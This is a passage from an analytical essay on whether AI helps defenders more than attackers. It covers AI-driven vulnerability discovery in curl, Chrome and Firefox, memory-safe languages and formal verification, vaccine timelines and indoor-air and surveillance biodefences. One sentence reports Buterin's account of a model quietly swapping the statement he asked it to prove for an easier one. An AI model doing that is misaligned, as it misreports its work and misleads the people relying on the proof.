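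The simple version also assumes that developers add no new flaws and that the two sides search independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that attackers and defenders might find the same flaws more often when they use automated tools than when people do the searching, which would help defenders. There is some evidence of this overlap. etn.se's *New problem* reports that maintainers can receive reports of the same flaw several days in a row, and different Anthropic models have repeatedly found the same flaws. But if attackers and defenders find a flaw on the same day, the defenders still need time to fix it.

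### Whether flaws are running out

After fixing 271 flaws in Firefox 150, Mozilla declared that "the defects are finite". Its *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months of expert work looking for a single flaw that machines couldn't find. Mythos Preview makes such flaws easy to find, and Mozilla had seen no kind of flaw that people could find but the model couldn't. The model also hadn't found any flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, which Mozilla takes as a sign that future models won't uncover entirely new kinds of flaw.

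The number of flaws could be finite and still very large. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers how flaws might even be "dense" in the mathematical sense, which roughly means that another one is always nearby.

Curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), reasoned in April that if AI had found nearly all the old flaws, all newly reported flaws would soon be recent additions to the code, and the number of bug fixes would fall. He saw no sign of either in curl's data. In *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025), he had put the average age of a curl vulnerability at discovery at about eight years.

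The numbers since April also suggest that curl has plenty of flaws left. Three releases in a row, ending in mid-October, fixed 18, 9 and 22 vulnerabilities. The total of 49 in under four months is about twice the 24 in all of 2016, which was still the record year in mid-2025. The maintainers refused to take vulnerability reports throughout July, so the drop to nine was probably not a sign of progress. In October, Stenberg saw no end to the reports and didn't expect them to decrease for several months.

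New searches also kept finding problems that earlier ones had not. A Mythos Preview scan found one minor vulnerability in May. In early June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, apparently using OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. A few days later, Stenberg wrote that one had already been confirmed as a vulnerability. In September, Anthropic's scanner found a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on a computer uploading data to it. Stenberg notes that curl had published only two other high-severity flaws since 2021.

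Serious flaws may still be running out faster than minor ones. Stenberg says that many AI reports now describe strange combinations of options that no real application would use. Even the September flaw was so hard to exploit that he thinks an attack would usually just crash the program. But curl is a favourable case. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he credits its record to decades of "relentless work and attention to details", and most programs have had much less of either.

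Chrome's numbers look more encouraging at first. Google fixed 1,072 flaws across versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. A release at the end of July fixed 370, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*. Google (2026) listed 327 fixes for version 152 in August.

This could mean that the easy flaws are running out, but Google was also moving to a new version every two weeks, so each version would contain fewer fixes even if the work continued at the same pace. Fixes also lag behind discovery. Version 152 fixed two critical flaws that Google had known about since March and May.

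Elsewhere, there was no sign by the summer that fewer flaws were being found. WeLiveSecurity counted 169 flaws in Microsoft's monthly updates in April, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July. Shoshitaishvili's team found Linux flaws faster than it could report them properly.

### New flaws from AI-written code

Even if AI finds all the old flaws, developers will keep adding new ones. Suppose a company's developers add 20 flaws a month, and an AI scan before release catches 90% of them, so two reach users. If the developers then use AI to write five times as much code, with twice as many flaws per line, they add 200 a month. The same scan now lets 20 through, as many as would have reached users before the change with no scan. The scan would have to catch 99% to bring the number back to two.

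These numbers are invented, but both changes are plausible. In his April 2026 essay, Schneier says programs people create by describing them to an AI are generally full of vulnerabilities. The models learned from a lot of insecure code, and many of their users know little about security. He expects models to improve, partly because AI that finds flaws can help train AI that writes code.

Mozilla says people can still understand Firefox's code, which limits how complicated its flaws can be. It warns that if AI makes programs too complicated for people to follow, flaws may become harder to find at least as fast as scanners improve.

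Developers may also choose more features over fewer flaws. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin expected this for software that isn't critical to security. That may be sensible for a game, but an attacker can use a flaw in an unimportant program to reach an important one on the same computer, unless the two programs are isolated from each other.

### Safer languages

Changing the programming language can prevent a whole class of flaws that a scanner would have to find one at a time. In C and C++, the developer has to make sure that the program uses only the memory it should. The image code in the invented hospital case writes outside that memory. In a *memory-safe* language such as Rust, the same mistake would normally stop the program before it wrote anything there.

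The serious curl flaw from September was a *use-after-free*, in which a program keeps using memory after giving it up. A malicious server could fill that memory with its own data to take control. Stenberg says a memory-safe language could probably have prevented this, but he has no plans to rewrite curl. A rewrite would be slow and introduce new mistakes, the team members aren't Rust experts, and curl runs on many more kinds of system than Rust does.

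Google is replacing Chrome's C++ code with Rust piece by piece, starting with parts that have had many flaws, such as those that read images and fonts. The vast majority of Chrome is still in C++, so Google is also adding protections to the old code. One is meant to neutralise up to 90% of use-after-free flaws in a part of the browser that handles graphics, with some loss of speed. Google expects such protections to bring diminishing returns within a few years and sees Rust as the long-term solution. It hopes AI will speed up projects that would otherwise take years or never happen.

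But even a complete rewrite in Rust would leave some flaws. Mozilla, which helped lead the language's development, notes that Rust prevents only certain kinds of flaws, though very common ones. A Rust program can still show one patient's records to another if the developer gets the access rules wrong.

### Proving that code is correct

*Formal verification* can also rule out mistakes of that sort. It requires the developer to write a *specification*, an exact statement of what the code must do, and a mathematical proof that the code does it. A computer then checks every step of the proof. For the image code, the specification might be that it never writes outside its reserved memory, whatever size the file gives. The proof would cover every possible image, not only those used in testing.

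Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Park, who has written a guide to verifying financial programs in the proof language Lean, says that sizeable projects took several person-years. AI can now write the proofs, and Lean rejects any that are wrong. In one of Park's experiments, the AI succeeded on its own with a setup that had needed a person's help with the hard parts six months earlier.

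The best test so far of what this achieves involved lean-zip, a file-compression program. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved, among other things, that decompressing a compressed file of up to a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude then attacked a copy of the program with the proofs removed to hide that the code was verified. Across 105 million automated tests, it found no memory errors in the verified code.

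It did find two flaws elsewhere. One was a memory error in Lean's C++ supporting code, which every Lean program relies on. The other was in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file falsely labelled as containing an enormous amount of data could crash the program.

Most of the other AI-assisted projects are unfinished or cover small, critical pieces of software:

- The Ethereum Foundation's *Formal Verification and the $20M zkEVM Initiative* describes work to verify cryptographic components that Ethereum will need to resist quantum computers.
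- Yoichi Hirai is using AI to build a verified version of the engine that runs Ethereum's programs. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, he describes making 200 to 600 changes a day, often from his phone.
- A programme called Signal Shot is funding a proof of the software behind the messaging app Signal, according to Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*.

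### Buterin's case for verification, and its limits

Buterin (2026) made the broader argument in a May essay that ChainCatcher published in English as *What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?* He thinks that AI's ability to find flaws is a serious but temporary problem, and that defenders will end up better off than before. His reasons include formal verification, safer languages, better testing and *sandboxing*, which confines a program so that it can do little harm if an attacker takes it over.

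He thinks verification works best when the goal is much simpler than the code. An AI could write a very fast program that no person can read, then prove that it always gives the same results as a slow, readable version. People would only have to check the readable one.

Much of the essay is about how verified software fails. Developers often verify one part of a program and leave the dangerous flaw in another, as with lean-zip. They may also forget to specify something important. One of the essay's examples is CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor). In 2011, researchers found that it could produce invalid instructions, because its makers had assumed that another program would catch numbers that were too large. A proof about software also doesn't protect against a spy who measures a device's power use to work out its secret key.

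The deepest problem is that no proof can show that a program does what people want, because nobody can fully write down what people want. An AI can also get the statement wrong. Buterin says that one model replaced the statement he had asked it to prove with an easier one. Someone still has to read the final statement and decide whether it is right. In *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, Chaliasos (2026) expects such reviews to become a discipline of their own. He works for a security firm that sells verification, but he also calls verification specialised and expensive.

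Buterin therefore expects only a small, carefully verified core of software, such as part of an operating system, to become secure. The less reliable programs around it would have as few permissions as possible. At the hospital, the scan viewer might still contain flaws, but an attacker who took it over couldn't reach the patient records. This would limit the harm from AI-written code if the hospital's computers were built this way.

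### How long the transition might last

Schneier's essay considers new and existing software separately. For new software, he thinks AI will favour defenders, because developers can find and fix flaws as they write. He is especially hopeful about "instant software", which an AI writes for one person or organisation. Attackers usually can't get a copy to study, and the owner may delete the program before anyone finds a flaw. But he expects many of these programs to stay in use for a long time.

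He is less optimistic about existing software. He expects AI to become good at finding flaws in commercial products without their source code, so keeping the code secret will offer less protection. Fixing old flaws also exposes users, because attackers can study each patch. For this reason, a LessWrong post, *vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, predicts a rough transition, although it argues that AI will favour defence in the long run.

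Nobody knows how long this will last. Stenberg asks whether the tools will keep improving for two years, ten or fifty. One reader of his April post expected serious reports to become rare again by the end of 2026, but curl was still overloaded in October. Chaliasos expects the protection of critical cryptographic software to change substantially within a few years, and within months at the most careful projects.

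A few years is plausible for browsers and cloud services, whose makers have large security teams and can update their users' software quickly. Google says it can take as little as one or two days to assess a flaw in Chrome and write, test and release a fix, after which the main delay is waiting for people to restart the browser. Google is working on ways to replace parts of Chrome while the browser is running.

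The transition will take much longer for equipment that must be replaced, such as old industrial controllers. Schneier on Security agreed in April with Mozilla's view of defenders' chances, provided defenders can make patches and get them to users quickly.

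## Vaccines: fast design and slow testing, production and delivery

A software maker can run thousands of tests on a patch overnight, but a vaccine developer has to inject people and wait for results. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is a good case for measuring how much speeding up design can help, because its design took about three days and the dates of the later stages are public.

### Moderna's 343 days

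The vaccine uses *mRNA*, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The recipient's cells use these instructions to make the coronavirus's spike protein, which the immune system learns to recognise. To design the vaccine, scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) needed only the virus's genetic sequence, which became public on 10 January 2020. Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020) report in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* that they worked out a suitable version of the spike within 24 hours. The fact-checking site Gigafact dates Moderna's final design to 13 January.

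The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Most of the dates below come from Moderna's announcement (2020).

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling the design | 10–13 January | 3 | 1% |
| Making the first batch and testing it in the laboratory and in animals | 13 January – 16 March | 63 | 18% |
| Early human trials, up to the start of the large trial | 16 March – 27 July | 133 | 39% |
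| Large trial, up to the main result | 27 July – 30 November | 126 | 37% |
| FDA review | 30 November – 18 December | 18 | 5% |
| **Total** | | **343** | **100%** |

Protection came later still, because someone who got a first dose on 18 December was due a second 28 days later, and the large trial counted cases only from two weeks after the second dose. The 94% protection it measured would have begun on about day 385. The United States opened vaccination to all adults by 19 April 2021 (day 465), and many other countries took longer.

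If an AI had produced the same design instantly, the FDA could have authorised the vaccine at most three days earlier. Halving the length of the large trial would have saved 63 days. Saving three days would still help while infections double every week, because about a quarter fewer people would have been infected by the time the vaccine arrived. But the work other than design still took 340 days, so an article in War on the Rocks goes too far when it infers from the design of mRNA vaccines in hours that defence can keep pace with the development of biological weapons.

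The three days also exclude the earlier research that made them possible. Corbett and colleagues had studied MERS, a related coronavirus, as a model for the whole group, and already knew how to hold the spike in the shape that produces the most useful antibodies. Moderna's chief executive called the vaccine the result of a ten-year journey. For a virus from a family nobody has studied this way, finding the right target could take years, and AI might save much more than three days.

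### What AI has improved so far

Better design can also save time in production and delivery. If a vaccine works at half the dose, the same factory can supply twice as many people. If it can be kept in an ordinary refrigerator, more clinics can store it.

The best-known laboratory result of this kind comes from LinearDesign, an algorithm that a team led by Baidu Research published in 2023. An enormous number of mRNA sequences produce the same protein, but some break down faster than others. LinearDesign found an optimised sequence for the coronavirus spike protein in 11 minutes. In mice, its vaccines produced up to 128 times as many antibodies as vaccines designed by a standard method. People may respond less strongly than mice, so the dose a person needs may not fall by the same factor.

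Other tools help decide what to put in the vaccine. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) cites VaxSeer, a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that predicts which flu strains a vaccine should contain. Its developers compared its choices with the World Health Organization's over ten seasons. For one major type of flu, VaxSeer's choice matched the circulating viruses better in nine of the ten. The test was retrospective, so nobody received a vaccine that VaxSeer had chosen. Experts have to choose flu strains months in advance because production is slow, so better predictions reduce the harm from that delay without shortening it.

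At least one vaccine with a computer-designed protein has been tested in people. In June 2022, South Korea approved SKYCovione, a Covid-19 vaccine built on protein particles that University of Washington researchers had designed with software. It had produced more antibodies than AstraZeneca's vaccine in a trial of about 4,000 adults. But approval came 18 months after Moderna's authorisation, and the design software was older than today's AI models. SKYCovione is evidence that computer-designed vaccines can work in people, but not that they become available sooner.

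Richard Moulange, who works on biosecurity, complains that many papers on AI tools for biology promise to "accelerate vaccine development" without checking whether vaccine developers need the tool or can fit it into their work. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, he proposes randomised trials of how much AI helps expert defenders, like existing trials of how much it helps students with laboratory work.

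### The first batch and the first volunteers

Moderna finished its first batch for human use on 7 February, 25 days after settling the design. Making mRNA takes weeks, but according to Corbett and colleagues, making the cell lines and purified protein for some older kinds of vaccine typically takes more than a year. So choosing mRNA over an older kind of vaccine saved the most time at this stage.

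The batch then spent 17 days in testing, and another 21 days passed before the first volunteer got a dose. AI can analyse test results quickly, but it can't speed up the tests themselves. A standard sterility test, for example, keeps samples warm for 14 days to see whether any microbes grow.

Animal tests involve similar waits. In one experiment by Corbett and colleagues, mice got two doses three weeks apart and were exposed to the virus five weeks after the second, so the researchers waited eight weeks for the result. They also gave some mice doses too small to protect them fully, to check whether the vaccine could make the disease worse, as older vaccines against measles and another respiratory virus had in some children. They found no sign of this in the mice, and NIH's *Peer-reviewed report on Moderna COVID-19 vaccine publishes* later showed the same for people in the large trial. A model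 might predict which designs are likely to cause such harm, but regulators would need a lot of evidence before they accepted the prediction in place of the experiment.

Moderna saved time by starting production while the animal tests were still going on. If the vaccine had failed in mice, the company would have wasted a batch.

The first human trial gave 45 healthy adults one of three doses. Four people got the lowest dose first, then four got the middle one, and the researchers waited about a week after the first injections in those groups before trying the highest. Three people on the highest dose had severe reactions, mostly after the second injection. Moderna chose the middle dose for the large trial. Researchers have to observe reactions like these in people, and the second injection alone adds four weeks.

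### Why the large trial took four months

In the large trial, about 15,000 people received the vaccine and about 15,000 received a placebo, an injection with no vaccine in it. Researchers then had to wait for some of them to catch Covid-19. According to PPD, a company that helped run the trial, the main analysis required 151 cases, with earlier analyses at 53 and 106. In Moderna's final count, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group had fallen ill, an efficacy of about 94%.

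The trial takes longer when the virus is less common, so a country that controls an outbreak well makes its own vaccine harder to test. If 15 people in the placebo group fall ill each week and almost nobody in the vaccine group does, the trial reaches 151 cases in about ten weeks. If the virus is a tenth as common, the trial takes nearly two years, or needs ten times as many volunteers to finish as quickly.

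Forecasts can help speed up vaccine trials by showing where the virus is about to spread. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine division used DELPHI, an epidemic model from MIT, to choose sites for its large trial in 2020. With a good forecast, researchers can recruit volunteers where infections will be common, but they still have to wait for the infections to occur.

AI might also speed up recruitment, which took Moderna 87 days. In a randomised trial at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, staff searched patient records for people who could join a heart-failure study. Those who used a language model enrolled 35 people, and those who searched by hand enrolled 19, each from a group of about 2,200 patients. This is good evidence from a real clinic, but vaccine trials need healthy people who are likely to catch a new virus, and they are harder to find in hospital records than heart-failure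 patients.

If researchers know what level of antibodies protects people, they can measure antibodies a few weeks after vaccination instead of waiting for infections. *Examining protective effects of SARS-CoV-2 neutralizing antibodies after vaccination or monoclonal antibody* reports that Moderna's volunteers gave blood for this purpose four weeks after their second dose. SKYCovione's trial also compared antibodies. But for a new virus, nobody knows the protective level until a trial has counted infections. AI might estimate it from related viruses, most reliably for well-studied virus families.

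Checking a vaccine's safety takes time even when infections are plentiful. The FDA wanted at least half the volunteers to have been followed for two months after their last dose, and Moderna's trial had a median follow-up of nine weeks. Adding the four weeks between doses makes 91 days from the first injection. A faster analysis also wouldn't reveal very rare side effects. If a vaccine seriously harms one person in 100,000, a trial that vaccinates 15,000 has about a 14% chance of including even one case.

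### Production, review and delivery

Moderna expected to deliver about 20 million doses to the US government by the end of December 2020 and 100 to 125 million worldwide in the first quarter of 2021. Giving two doses to each of the roughly 258 million American adults would take 516 million doses. At 125 million a quarter, Moderna alone would have needed just over a year to supply them, even if it had sent none abroad.

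Doses were ready in December only because the government had paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Public money saved time at this stage by covering the loss if the trial failed. AI can help a factory plan its work and spot faulty batches, but the factory needs tanks, filters and trained staff first.

The FDA took 18 days to review Moderna's application. An AI that summarised the data and checked the calculations might have saved some of that time, though reviewers would still have had to make sure the AI was right. Faster review, a common proposal for biological defence, could have saved at most 18 days unless the FDA had also asked for less evidence.

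People then had to accept the vaccine. By May 2023, when the US government ended its Covid-19 emergency, about 70% of Americans had completed the first course. The rest lacked protection that was already available, as the hospital did with its updates. AI could help health services plan deliveries, book appointments and answer questions. But saving a few days on booking does little for someone who doesn't trust the vaccine or lives a day's journey from a clinic.

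### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021, the G7 group of rich countries backed a plan to have vaccines, treatments and tests available within 100 days of a new pandemic threat. In 2020, Moderna shipped its first vaccine batch for human trials on day 45. The same schedule would leave 55 days for the human trials and review, which took 298 days in 2020. Nine weeks of follow-up after two doses would alone take longer than those 55 days.

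The plan is therefore to do as much of the work as possible before the outbreak. Researchers make a *prototype vaccine* against one member of a virus family and test it in people, as the MERS work partly did for coronaviruses. When a related virus appears, they replace the vaccine's target and keep everything else. Thousands of people will have received the same kind of vaccine by then, so regulators will have safety data and a good idea of the dose. Regulators similarly let manufacturers change the strains in flu vaccines most years without a new trial that counts infections.

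Hospitals also have to agree in advance to take part in trials, with contracts signed and ethics approvals prepared. Factories have to stay open between pandemics, usually by making something else.

AI probably helps most with the prototype vaccines. Corbett and colleagues count 24 other virus families known to infect people, and a small team with good design tools could work on several at once. AI can also draft trial protocols. It helps less when a factory has no orders or a hospital has no research nurses, and each prototype still needs human trials.

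In January 2026 the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks the plan, judged the target "not yet achievable in many areas". Spending on research had fallen again in 2024, and in 2025 the United States closed a set of centres for antiviral drugs and Project NextGen, which had funded better Covid-19 vaccines. The secretariat found little recent progress on trial readiness and regulation, the stages that took longest or are hardest to speed up in a crisis. There was more progress on vaccines for mpox, Marburg, Nipah and pandemic flu, and on production in Africa. But nobody had properly tested whether all the parts would work together in an emergency.

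The secretariat's chair, Mona Nemer, wrote that the greatest concern was the widening gap between what science can do and what political and financial systems allow. This gap weakens the argument that giving defenders the same AI as attackers will protect people, because AI mainly improves what science can do.

### Whether biology favours the attacker

RAND's *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and three colleagues at the American research organisation, compares attackers and defenders in five respects. As Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarises it, the first four favour attackers:

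- A pathogen copies itself and spreads, while people have to make and deliver every dose of vaccine.
- An attack can cost far less than billions of doses, stockpiles and permanent response teams.
- An attacker can choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens, and defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- An attacker can fail and try again, while one failure of defence could be catastrophic.
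- Defenders have more money, better laboratories and the freedom to work openly, though cheaper biotechnology and AI may erode this advantage.

Moulange concludes from this that giving both sides a neutral tool isn't enough. An AI that designs proteins may help vaccine designers and attackers about equally, but the attackers' product then spreads by itself.

Some of these disadvantages are smaller than they look. Defenders don't need 1,500 vaccines if one prototype prepares them for a family of viruses, although some pathogens aren't viruses and a prototype may not work against every virus in its family. The difference in cost matters less when the defenders are governments that lost trillions of dollars to Covid-19, provided they keep funding vaccine work between pandemics.

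Attackers also have slow work to do. They need materials and practical skill, their experiments fail, and they have to hide all of it. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (August 2026), Steph Guerra, lead author of a later RAND study, said that AI was advancing very fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Some measures in that study would slow attackers further by restricting access to materials. But AI may be speeding up their work. Moulange notes OpenAI's 2025 warning that its coming models could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons if someone broke the models' safeguards.

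But a long attacker time (A) helps defenders less than it would in software, where a company can look for flaws before anyone attacks. Nobody can design a vaccine for a particular new pathogen until they know what it is. Suppose both sides get an AI on day 0, attackers release a pathogen on day 300 and scientists identify it on day 320. If the vaccine then takes Moderna's 343 days, the defender time (D) is 663 days and the gap is 363. If the attackers need 600 days instead, D becomes 963 and the gap is still 363. Giving defenders the AI 90 days earlier doesn't change the gap either if they spend those days waiting for a pathogen to appear.

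The extra time is useful only for work that doesn't depend on knowing the pathogen. If prototypes, trial networks and factories cut the response to 100 days, the gap in the example falls to 120 days. That would save a great many lives, but infections could still spread widely in 100 days. If they doubled every week with nothing to slow them, 100 cases would become about two million.

BioProcess International's *The Power of Universal Vaccines in the Fight Against Biological Warfare* argues for this reason that 100 days is too slow, and that governments should develop vaccines that each cover many related pathogens. If enough people had received one before an attack, there could be no gap for the pathogens it covers. But researchers have worked on a universal flu vaccine for decades without getting one approved. A universal vaccine would need the same slow trials as any other, and it would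 be hard to measure how well it prevents infection with a virus that doesn't exist yet. Healthy people would also have to agree to be vaccinated against a disease nobody has.

A stockpile avoids that last problem because people would get the vaccine only after an outbreak began. Delivery and the immune response would still take weeks, and until then people would need protection that works against almost any airborne disease, such as clean indoor air and good masks.

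## Biological defences installed before an outbreak

Filters and masks trap particles whatever virus they carry, so the slow work of making and installing them can happen before an outbreak. A school that fits air filters this year won't have to wait for them if an outbreak comes in 2029. Society's protection depends on how well these defences work and how many people have them when an outbreak begins.

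### Cleaning indoor air

People with an airborne infection breathe out particles that carry the virus, and these can stay in the air of a closed room for hours. Ventilation replaces the air. A HEPA (high-efficiency particulate air) filter traps the particles in a dense mesh. Germicidal ultraviolet light damages the virus while the particles are still in the air, so that it can't infect anyone.

Conventional germicidal lamps can harm skin and eyes, so installers enclose them or aim them above people's heads. *Far-UVC* lamps use a shorter wavelength, 222 nanometres instead of 254. This light barely penetrates living cells in the skin and eyes, according to *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, so it can shine on the air people are breathing.

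Engineers compare these methods in *equivalent air changes per hour*, the number of times an hour that ventilation would have to replace the room's air to have the same effect. *Contra Binder on far UVC and filtration* calculates that a $500 far-UVC lamp provides about 11.6 in a room of 30 square metres. If ventilation already provides two, the lamp raises the total to 13.6 and reduces live virus in well-mixed air about sevenfold. If ventilation already provides six, the lamp reduces live virus about threefold.

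In laboratory tests reported in *Efficacy of an upper room ultraviolet-C (UV-C) technology versus far UV-C light*, six air changes an hour cut the amount of a test virus in the air about 1,000-fold in an hour. Adding ultraviolet lamps raised the reduction to at least 400,000-fold. A portable HEPA filter helped less than the lamps.

Randomised trials in care homes have found much smaller effects on illness. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) studied 91 English homes. Residents had 0.99 respiratory infections per winter with filters and 1.04 without. After adjustment, this was an 8% reduction, but the data were consistent with anything from a 36% reduction to a 33% increase. A smaller Australian trial, *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care*, found infections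 in 25% of residents with purifiers and 34% without, a difference that could also be due to chance.

*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues) tested conventional ultraviolet lamps in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. The main analysis found 9% fewer infections, though this could have been chance. An unplanned second analysis found a statistically significant reduction of 12%.

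The most impressive result is also the least reliable. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) reports 88% fewer hospital-treated infections in a Danish care home with far-UVC lamps in its common rooms. But a second home, which had lamps in residents' rooms too, had only 31% fewer, which could be due to chance. More light shouldn't protect people less, so other differences between the homes probably explain much of the first home's result. The researchers didn't assign homes at random, and their team included the lamps' maker.

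Some of the trial equipment was weak. The English bedroom filters ran on their quietest setting, which would provide only about 1.7 air changes an hour in a 36-cubic-metre bedroom. Care workers also wash and feed residents at close range, where a virus can pass between them before any device cleans the air. Stronger systems might do better, especially in schools and offices, but no randomised trial has yet shown a fourfold reduction in infections, the figure Buterin uses.

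Few buildings have any of this equipment. Only 5 of the 91 English homes were already using air filters. The American health research agency ARPA-H is trying to improve the technology and the evidence through its BREATHE programme. ARPA-H's *BREATHE research teams kick off efforts to enhance indoor air quality* describes four teams that will test sensors and control software in sites including 60 schools, several hospitals and some daycare centres. The software is meant to estimate infection risk and increase ventilation or disinfection when it is high.

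AI could improve such software and save energy. It could also plan where to put lamps, as Kristensen and colleagues did with three-dimensional room models. But an electrician still has to mount the lamps, and buyers have to trust them. Tuenge, Arnold and Axelson (2026) found that makers of germicidal lamps need a lot of training to test their products and report the results accurately. *Exploring far UVC* adds that no single regulator oversees far-UVC, so no company wants to pay for the large trials that would persuade cautious institutions.

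### Masks

A mask cleans only the air its wearer breathes, so it works even in buildings that nobody has upgraded. An N95 mask has to filter out at least 95% of the particles in a standard test. Actual protection is lower if the mask leaks around the edges or the wearer takes it off to eat.

Masks are easy to store but hard to produce in large numbers at short notice, and many hospitals ran short in early 2020. Giving 10 million essential workers a new mask every day for 100 days would take a billion masks. With reusable respirators, the same workers would need only about 10 million, plus spare filters. AI could help a government predict where it will need this equipment, but the government has to buy it before the outbreak and deliver it quickly once the outbreak starts.

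### Noticing an unknown pathogen

Most laboratory tests for viruses use PCR, which copies a chosen piece of genetic material until there is enough to detect, so the laboratory has to know what to look for. SecureBio, which develops early-warning systems, gives the example in *Metagenomics* of a new mpox strain whose outbreak began in September 2023. Scientists identified the strain in January 2024, and the first validated PCR test for it appeared only that August.

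*Metagenomic sequencing* reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or a pool of nasal swabs. Software compares it with known organisms and flags anything unexpected, including signs of genetic engineering. According to Moulange, tools that identify engineered pathogens and trace their origin are especially useful because, unlike protein-design tools, they don't help attackers. The risk of being traced might also deter attackers.

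The largest public American dataset of wastewater sequencing comes from CASPER, a network that includes SecureBio. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) reports that the network had sampled 27 sites covering 13 million people, about 4% of the population. The network has detected bird flu, West Nile virus and measles. SecureBio (2026) reports that it once detected a single measles infection in an area of more than a million people. But SecureBio hasn't established how many measles cases the network missed.

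SecureBio now gives flagged sequences to frontier AI models, which handle the clear cases. This has cut human reviewers' work by about 80%, but review is only one step between collecting a sample and warning someone. In March 2026, the network's fastest warning took seven days.

In August, SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to cut the usual time to a warning from 14 days to three. SecureBio expects most of the improvement to come from better transport, laboratory automation and faster data processing, with little new research. If infections double every three days, a warning 11 days sooner comes when about one-thirteenth as many people have been infected.

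That may still be too late to stop the outbreak. *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection of stealth* argues that a pathogen designed to spread unnoticed is unlikely to be detected in time to suppress it, but that a warning would still bring major benefits after one person in 1,000 had been infected, or about 340,000 people in the United States.

*Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a computer model, sampling the environment detected outbreaks sooner than wearable sensors or monitoring people's symptoms. The advantage shrank for diseases that spread very easily or caused symptoms in most people. Sequencing environmental samples is therefore most valuable against a disease that spreads quietly, like the weapons in *AI 2027*.

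### From an alarm to a decision

An early warning saves time only if someone acts on it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) describes a 2025 alarm. A contractor sequencing American wastewater found pieces of the coronavirus spike protein alongside sequences that looked synthetic, and said it couldn't rule out something malicious.

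The report reached public health leaders just before a holiday weekend. It contained unlabelled diagrams and jargon, and didn't explain how or why the contractor had collected the samples. Officials needed several days and urgent expert help to learn that the finding was a contaminant introduced during sequencing. If it had been a real pathogen, with infections doubling every three days, infections would have quadrupled during six days of uncertainty.

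Acting on every alarm would also strain resources. In 2024, signs of H5 bird flu in wastewater led to investigations that took a lot of staff time. The virus turned out to come from milk processing and from washing farm vehicles, not from human infections.

AI could have explained the 2025 report in plain language and suggested checks for contamination, but it couldn't have given an official the authority to warn hospitals or close schools. The Center for Health Security wants governments to agree in advance on levels of concern, the action each one requires and who can order it. Air filters that run all year avoid the delay of deciding whether an alarm is real.

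### Testing Buterin's estimate

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin considers three ways to reduce the spread of an airborne disease. Better air cuts transmission fourfold, instant testing threefold and stronger immunity 1.5-fold, which multiply to an 18-fold reduction. He concludes that together they could stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

His figures leave out how many people have each defence. Suppose a defence cuts transmission by a factor f wherever it is in place, and covers a share c of the situations in which people would infect each other. Averaging the covered and uncovered situations gives

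**overall reduction = 1 / (1 − c + c/f)**

At 50% coverage, better air leaves 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 62.5% of transmission, a 1.6-fold reduction. If the three defences work independently, their reductions multiply:

| Coverage of each defence | Better air | Instant testing | Stronger immunity | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.2-fold |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.9-fold |
| 90% | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 11-fold |
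| 100% | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 18-fold |

If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, a 2.9-fold reduction lowers that to just over one, so the outbreak still grows, but very slowly. With measles, where the usual figure is around 15, each person would still infect about five.

At 50% coverage, better technology can't make up for missing installations. Even a perfect air cleaner would only halve transmission, because the other half would happen where none was installed, and three perfect defences together would reduce it only eightfold. If AI doubled the lamps' effect from fourfold to eightfold, the overall reduction would rise from 2.9-fold to 3.2-fold. Raising the coverage of today's lamps from 50% to 75% would increase it to 4.1-fold.

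The assumption of independence could be too generous. If the same half of situations had all three defences and the other half had none, the reduction would be only 1.9-fold. That could happen if only wealthy cities bought the defences. But governments could also do better by starting with the crowded rooms where most infections occur, since half of all transmission may happen in far fewer than half of all buildings.

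The individual factors are also uncertain. ARPA-H asks the BREATHE teams for a 25% reduction in respiratory illness. If transmission fell by the same share, better air would cut it 1.33-fold instead of fourfold, and the effect of the full package would fall from 18-fold to sixfold even with complete coverage. Instant testing also requires each infected person to find out within hours and stay at home. Wastewater sequencing can't provide that because it shows that someone in a city is infected but not who. No health service gives its whole population a general immune boost.

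### Money and will

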